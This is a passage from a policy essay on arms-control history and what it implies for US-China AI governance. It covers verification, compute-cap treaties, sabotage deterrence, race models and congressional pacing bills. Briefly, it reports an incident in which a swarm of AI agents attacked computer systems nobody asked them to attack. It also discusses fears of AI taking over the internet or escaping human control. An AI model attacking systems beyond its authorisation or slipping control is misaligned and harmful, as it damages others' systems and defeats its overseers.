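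Clever inspection design can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American negotiators proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. By then Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were using secrecy largely to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader can create an opportunity for arms control.

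### Telling weapons from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies and identified two properties that make some much harder to inspect than others. One is that military and civilian uses look alike to an outsider, so inspectors have to examine the technology closely. The other is that armies and businesses use the technology widely, so a close look will reveal many unrelated secrets. A technology with both properties falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

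| Technology | Military use easy to recognise | Widely used | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Yes | A deal that spies can check from outside | Limits from 1922 to 1936 |
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | The best prospects | Limits from 1972, later cuts |
| Germ weapons since the 1950s | No | Yes | No reliable deal | A ban without inspectors |
| AI | No | Yes | No reliable deal | No treaty |

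Coe and Vaynman's argument leads to much the same predictions. A state can count a rival's battleships with spies and its missile silos with satellites, but it can check a germ laboratory or an AI model only from the inside.

The two studies give different reasons why missile limits became possible. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but froze the number of long-range missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviets launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, often with the same boosters. Later they put the missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites.

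This disagreement matters for AI. If better sensors made past treaties work, engineers might be able to build suitable ones for data centres. But if a treaty works only when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, sensors may not help much, because an army and a bank can use the same AI model.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had the three largest navies and were building battleships they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, some of them unfinished. They signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922 and got rid of most of the ships on Hughes's list.

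The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage rather than 60, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would accept less.

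The treaty did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". Spies were worse at detecting small violations. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, the limit for a cruiser, but they weighed more than 11,000. Coe and Vaynman note that the British considered such small excesses unimportant because they would notice a large one.

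Competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many of the largest size allowed. Britain, the United States and Japan failed to agree on limits for smaller ships in 1927, but in the 1930 London Naval Treaty they limited how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines each could have. The United States and Japan also turned four unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the earlier treaty allowed. The two Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

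The great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces too, but could not agree on how to check them. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in stock, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

Japan resented its smaller quota and announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits ended two years later. Japan then built the two heaviest battleships in history behind screens, and the United States still didn't know the size of the ships' guns when war came. It was much easier for other countries to find out that Japan was building a battleship than to learn how good it was.

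The Washington Naval Treaty restrained battleship building for 14 years, though governments that were short of money might have cut back without it. It lasted only as long as Japan was willing to accept third place. Peter Salib warns that China will not sign a deal that keeps it in second place for ever, and the same warning would have applied to Japan in the 1930s.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed a treaty to prevent a nuclear arms race. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, suggested that an international authority should own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working.

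The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have had to stop its own bomb project while the United States stayed armed, and it did not want foreign inspectors across its territory. By the end of the year the plan had no real chance. Acting early had not made a deal easy, because the United States was already ahead and neither side would go first and trust the other to follow.

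The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had the narrower aim of keeping the bomb from spreading beyond the five countries that already had it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) notes that many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They have to go inside nuclear plants, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Vaynman and Volpe think countries accept this because nuclear plants are usually isolated from the rest of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the inspections for industrial espionage. But it also saw that the inspections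 could prove to the Soviets that it wasn't building a bomb, giving them less reason to attack.

Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme in the 1980s at sites it had not declared, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995, but North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

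It is hard to say how much of the difference between 25 and nine is due to the treaty. The forecasts may have been too high, since many countries that could build a bomb did not want one. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs before they joined the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy pressure from the United States, which protected them. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991.

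Comparing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members can overstate its effect, because countries that don't want the bomb are more likely to sign. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using each country's record on other treaties to estimate how willing it was to join them. They still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argues that from the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions was a major reason countries didn't seek them, especially countries that depended on the United States. The two explanations are compatible, because the treaty gave the United States a rule to enforce and inspectors to report violations.

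The treaty did little to stop the race between the superpowers. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The treaty is better evidence that two rivals can cooperate to keep a weapon from everyone else. The United States and China share that interest today. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

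### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had no proof, and they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes,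 defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, raising both of the problems Coe and Vaynman describe. It argued that inspections would reveal too little to catch cheats, and that they might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defences against germ warfare.

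Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is fair for most of its members, which had little use for germ weapons anyway, but generous if the convention is judged as a treaty between rivals, because the Soviet Union ran a huge illegal programme for about 20 years.

### The wider record

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. They classify only six as outright failures. Many of the successes restricted things few armies wanted, such as weapons on the moon or ammunition that leaves fragments X-rays can't detect. The two also count the Tokugawa gun restrictions as a success lasting about 250 years, although Japanese villagers kept their guns. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important obstacle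 to arms control.

Simple prohibitions have usually lasted longer than rules about how to use a weapon. Before the First World War, governments agreed that a warship must warn a merchant ship before sinking it and make sure the crew were safe. Submarines could hardly do this, because they were vulnerable on the surface and had no room for passengers. German submarines mostly obeyed at first. But Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913, and told them to fire on pursuing submarines. Germany began sinking ships without warning in 1915, in retaliation for a British blockade.

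Agreements are also easier when fewer countries have to take part, but they can break down when a country outside them becomes important. The United States left a treaty on missile defence in 2002 because it was worried about North Korea and Iran. Both Russia and the United States complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China. Russia's tests of a banned missile became public in 2012, and the United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014. Neither the publicity nor the accusation made Russia comply, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

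Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military uses of AI impractical. "No gas" was a clear rule for soldiers, but "no AI" would cover everything from targeting to maintenance schedules, and people disagree about what counts as AI. They think governments could still agree on narrower rules, for example about AI and nuclear weapons.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Some researchers want to restrict the development of powerful AI rather than its use in war. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction, published a more detailed plan in 2025.

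*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine do what people want. If so, an American superintelligence would endanger China even if the Americans meant no harm, and a Chinese one would likewise endanger the United States. Each country would then have a selfish reason to stop, provided the other stops too. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt that might last for decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

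The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would limit the number of calculations that a developer can use to train a model:

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would stop all frontier development. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

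Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a data centre monitored by inspectors. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach the banned level. Intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls, then sanctions, and possibly efforts to disrupt their projects.

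### Would it work?

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need to look inside an AI system to find out what it was for, which could expose many other secrets. Scher and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by limiting every large training run, so inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a model was for an army or a hospital. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have harmed their economies too much.

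Inspections could still leak secrets, as Scher and colleagues accept, because inspectors would have to enter data centres that hold valuable commercial models and perhaps intelligence files. They hope that engineers can build tamper-resistant devices into chips to show whether someone is training a model or just running one, much as the INF sensor detected a missile without revealing its design. Until such devices are ready, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips.

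A limit on training runs would also become less effective as methods improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling each year to about a third of the previous year's figure. At that rate, in a little more than four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴, without being monitored. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of progress.

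Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They expect to enforce this by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using spies, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely hidden for 15 years. The germ weapons convention had no interviews or inspectors, so the AI agreement might do better. AI models now do a growing share of AI research, though, so a secret project may soon need far fewer people who could reveal it.

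A country could break the agreement quickly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about as much compute as 81,000 H100s. Even at half speed, a training run there could reach the banned level in seven hours. A run a thousand times larger, closer to what a frontier model needs, would take more than nine months and give other countries time to react. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, which might give other countries a decade or more of warning. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

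Another question is how long the talks would take. Negotiations on the INF Treaty took seven years, while AI now improves greatly within one. The Washington conference took less than three months, but its members did not have to agree on inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with small steps, such as sharing information, and adding limits as political support grows. They admit that governments don't yet want the full agreement. They also warn that if developers built AI that could automate AI research before the agreement was in place, it would need much more intrusive controls, because governments would have to restrict how people use models as well as how they train them. Anthropic's growing use of its own models for research suggests that such AI may be close.

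### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence as a substitute for trust. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt used to head Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which sold data services to AI developers and the American military. They expect a country that sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI to sabotage the rival's project. If every country knows this, none should try to race ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

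In their account, a government would begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Nobody would have to sign a treaty or let inspectors in. The three authors also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Covert sabotage has some precedent. The Stuxnet computer program, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and carried on. A corrupted training run might likewise set a developer back only weeks or months.

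The comparison with nuclear war has serious weaknesses. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, and governments may disagree about when a project has become threatening. A country could move its work to hidden or scattered data centres. It might also treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, and the attacker could not be sure how severely the country would retaliate.

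Threats of sabotage could also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that a country expecting attacks on its data centres will not want foreign inspectors to learn where they are and how they work. Scher and colleagues still keep disruption as a last resort against countries that break or reject their agreement. A threat to disrupt a country's work if it is caught cheating is easier to understand than one that depends on a government's private judgement about a rival's progress.

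### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that their armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications "as soon as possible".

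Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the nuclear understanding of 2024, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In its own account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

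*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. An officer who spends an hour checking a target is involved in the decision, but so is one who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds. Outsiders could not tell which kind of review had taken place. By Scharre and Lamberth's standards, this is a weak rule because it draws no clear line and gives neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

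The incident channel is more practical because it doesn't require either side to reveal how its AI works. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this general approach for technologies in the dead zone, where governments can observe what a rival does more easily than what it has. But this approach lets governments respond only after the damage is done. A hotline might stop an accident with an AI system from turning into a war, but it would not slow the race to build such systems. By early December 2026 the two governments had announced no inspections and no limits on training runs, chips or research.

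## Can the leading country slow itself down and stay ahead?

Without a treaty, the United States could still slow its own AI developers by law and hope to stay ahead of China. Many American politicians think the country would then lose its lead. When Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing on the AI race in 2025, he urged the country to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes a similar objection to Dario Amodei's proposal that developers slow down.

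### What safety rules cost

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". Giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules would slow the country significantly, and arriving first would make it safer. Abiri disputes all three assumptions.

The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025 on a leaderboard where the public compares chatbots. Abiri concludes that a temporary lead is not worth permanent risks. But a short lead also leaves little room to slow down, so Cruz could cite the same figures.

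Since 2023 China has also required security assessments and content reviews before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Regulators later cleared most leading Chinese models within weeks, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 services. However, the government had already softened its draft rules to help the industry, and many of the remaining rules concerned the content chatbots may show the public. Such rules do not stop a company from training a more powerful model in private. They show that China does regulate AI, but they are weak evidence that it would match an American law that slowed development.

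Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow an industry comes mostly from outside AI. British financial start-ups that tested their products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and reformed the process. These examples compare an efficient regulator with a slower one, but they don't compare regulation with its absence. Abiri also concedes that bad rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

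A safety test that takes a few weeks is unlikely to erase a US lead of several months. A law whose purpose is to slow AI needs a different defence.

### How rivalry makes developers careless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of teams racing to create a powerful AI. Chance gives each team a level of skill. The team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe). Precautions take time, so the AI goes to the team with the highest value of

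*skill − caution*

If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 minus its rivalry. A team with a rivalry of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with a rivalry of 1 considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, each chooses

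*caution = range of possible skill ÷ (number of teams × rivalry)*

or 1, if the formula gives more than that. Stronger rivalry makes losing worse, so teams take more risks to win. Extra teams also lower caution, because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win in a crowded race.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team chooses

*caution = its lead in skill ÷ rivalry*

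again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

The table shows the average chance of disaster when skill ranges from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Rivalry | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Information about competitors' progress raises the danger because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. With full rivalry and open information, the leader can be no more cautious than its lead allows, so two equally skilled teams would take no precautions.

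This gives some support to export controls, since a country with a longer lead can be more careful. But if controls doubled both the leader's advantage and the rivalry, they would fail to make the leader any more careful than before.

The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything and that every precaution slows a team down. It also assumes that each team chooses its level of caution once and cannot copy the others, that no government can intervene, and that everyone judges the risk correctly. Real developers release one model after another, learn from each other's work and disagree about the danger. A company that thinks disaster is very unlikely would take more risks than the model predicts, even with no rival. The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not their precautions. Inspectors who check precautions could still help,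 because a team that can see its rival being careful has less reason to skimp on its own safety.

### The arithmetic of a lead

In late 2026 the American lead in AI models was perhaps nine months. Brookings puts it more loosely at several months or more. Suppose that it is nine months, measured at America's normal rate of progress, and that American developers slow to half speed. The time until China catches up is

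*lead ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed)*

If America slows to half its normal speed while China continues at America's normal speed, China gains half a month every month and closes a nine-month lead in 18 months (9 ÷ 0.5). If export controls and other forms of denial hold China to 70 percent of America's normal speed, it catches up in 45 months (9 ÷ 0.2). A three-month lead would last a third as long in each case.

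The leader can also use the formula to work out how much total delay would use up its lead. In 18 months at half speed, American developers would make nine months of progress, leaving them nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. They could slow down more gently for longer, but the lead would still be gone once the total delay reached nine months. If denial held China to 70 percent, the 45 months at half speed would delay American developers by 22.5 months. A leader can therefore delay the frontier by more than its lead only if something slows the rival as well.

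The 70 percent figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured how much the chip controls slow Chinese research. It also relies on the assumption that China's speed is independent of America's, which is probably wrong. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

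To see how much this could matter, suppose that China normally keeps pace with the United States from nine months behind, partly through its own research and partly by copying. Suppose also that it copies less as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy:

*rival's speed = own research + copying × (current lead ÷ 9)*

The table shows what happens when the United States slows to half speed, without any new controls.

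| Share of China's normal progress from copying | American lead after 18 months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | China moves ahead |
| 30% | 2.2 months | China catches up after about 27 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months | The lead keeps shrinking but never quite closes |
| 70% | 4.2 months | The lead settles at about 2.6 months |

If China gets half its progress by copying, its own research proceeds at only half speed. China could then approach the American frontier but not pass it if the United States slowed to half speed. If the United States also stopped the copying by protecting its models from distillation, it could keep its full nine-month lead at that speed, so the two policies would reinforce each other. But the share of China's progress that comes from copying is unknown, and it may fall as Chinese researchers improve.

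China might also slow down for political reasons if its effort is partly a response to America's. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and author, rejects the idea that China would keep racing and win if the United States slowed. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls that belief "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about AI in the two countries.

These calculations all assume steady progress. If AI reaches a stage where it greatly speeds up AI research, a rival that gets there while the leader is still holding back could close the remaining gap much faster.

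### Amodei's plan

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September he had changed his mind, partly because he thought recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up AI progress since the summer. He was also swayed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

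In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators about the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
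2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

The agreement among developers could be illegal, because competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wants government support to get round this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

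Amodei's plan to slow AI development depends on export controls. He accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, so a nine-month lead would not allow the year or two he wants unless something also slowed China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington to tighten the controls by cracking down on smuggling and remote access to data centres.

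China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. The two aims do partly conflict. Salib would threaten China with trade restrictions to get a deal, but such a threat works only if the United States is prepared to relax them in return. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the talks go on.

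In Part 2 of the essay, published on November 30, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He would also let the government block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, not just its sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backs three bills to tighten export controls and wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas.

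Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect a ruinous loss, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

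Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown. The 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue.

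These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the United States could adopt the waiting period and stay ahead, because a delay of two to five months is well within a nine-month lead. That delay is also much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so he would need stronger measures as well.

Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any lead the United States could have. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

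### Objections to the plan

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei sincerely fears AI but trusts companies too much to regulate themselves. Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

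Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Banks have to admit those supervisors and face heavy penalties if they break the rules, whereas Anthropic chose to admit its evaluators. Karpf also expects many evaluators to want jobs at the companies they are checking, which pay far more. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

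This objection is strong against voluntary evaluation but weaker against the whole plan. Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed a legal duty for every leading developer. A law would answer the point about penalties. A law alone would not stop evaluators from hoping for a job at Anthropic, so Congress would also need to decide who pays them and whether they may later join the companies they inspect.

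*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead in AI would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. One country may have the best model while another has more robots, factories or engineers. To dominate democracies with AI-driven drones, as Amodei fears, China would also have to manufacture the drones, supply them and defeat the other side's defences. Bauschard would therefore ask what each advantage lets a country do, and whether its rival can counter it.

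He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that people may lose control of advanced AI while expecting it to obey the Chinese government if China builds it first. In fact, Amodei says that Chinese developers might lose control of AI, and that if they did not, their government could use it to dominate others. These two dangers call for different policies, though, because a lead helps to deter a hostile government but offers little protection from an AI that nobody controls.

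Bauschard worries most that a large American lead could cause a war. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American projects before the advantage became permanent. If so, controls that give the United States more months to be careful could also give China a stronger reason to attack during those months, a risk that calculations of the lead leave out.

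### What Congress could slow

A slowdown can mean several things in law. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. The proposals before Congress also take different approaches. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, while three other major proposals would regulate the most advanced AI. The publication Transformer compared those three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

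| Proposal | What it would slow | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Models that the government blocks as dangerous; it sets no binding federal safety standards | Leading AI developers |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The release of every advanced model, until the government approves it | Leading AI developers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Dangerous models, and the growth of capabilities if the government sets a limit | Leading AI developers |
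| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until a regulator has rules in place | Any person or organisation under US law |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing directly | The companies that agreed to it |

Delaying a model's release may not delay the company's research. A developer waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act might still use its unreleased model to build the next one, unless the regulator also restricted internal use. A rule that delayed only the release could protect the public from a dangerous product without slowing the race. It could even lengthen the American lead, because foreign companies would have to wait longer to distil the model.

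The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, since it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would address much of Karpf's objection, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, twice as long as a nine-month lead.

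The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would slow American developers most. It also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, so it could affect models well short of superintelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine. That ban would target the same process as Amodei's waiting period but forbid it altogether.

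None of these bills could directly slow a laboratory in China. Congress could keep a Chinese company from selling an unapproved model in the United States, but it would struggle to stop Americans from downloading an open-weight one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, has no legal force. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could expose a careless company, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

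Congress has passed none of the bills, so nobody has measured their effects. The most important unknown is how much a waiting period or an approval rule would slow research inside a company, since Lifland's figures come from a forecasting model. It is also unclear whether American developers would move work abroad, and how much Chinese developers would slow down if they had less to copy. Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide some evidence of how much a waiting period slows research, but only if evaluators recorded the pace of the company's research before and after the wait was introduced and compared it with the pace at a company that did not wait.

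## Does building faster win the race instead?

None of the bills before Congress could slow a laboratory in China, and many American politicians would rather outbuild China than restrain anyone. A technical lead should be judged by the same test as a law, by how long it lasted and what the leader gained from it. Historians can date to the month the leads in the best-known arms races of the twentieth century.

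| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |

### Battleships after HMS Dreadnought

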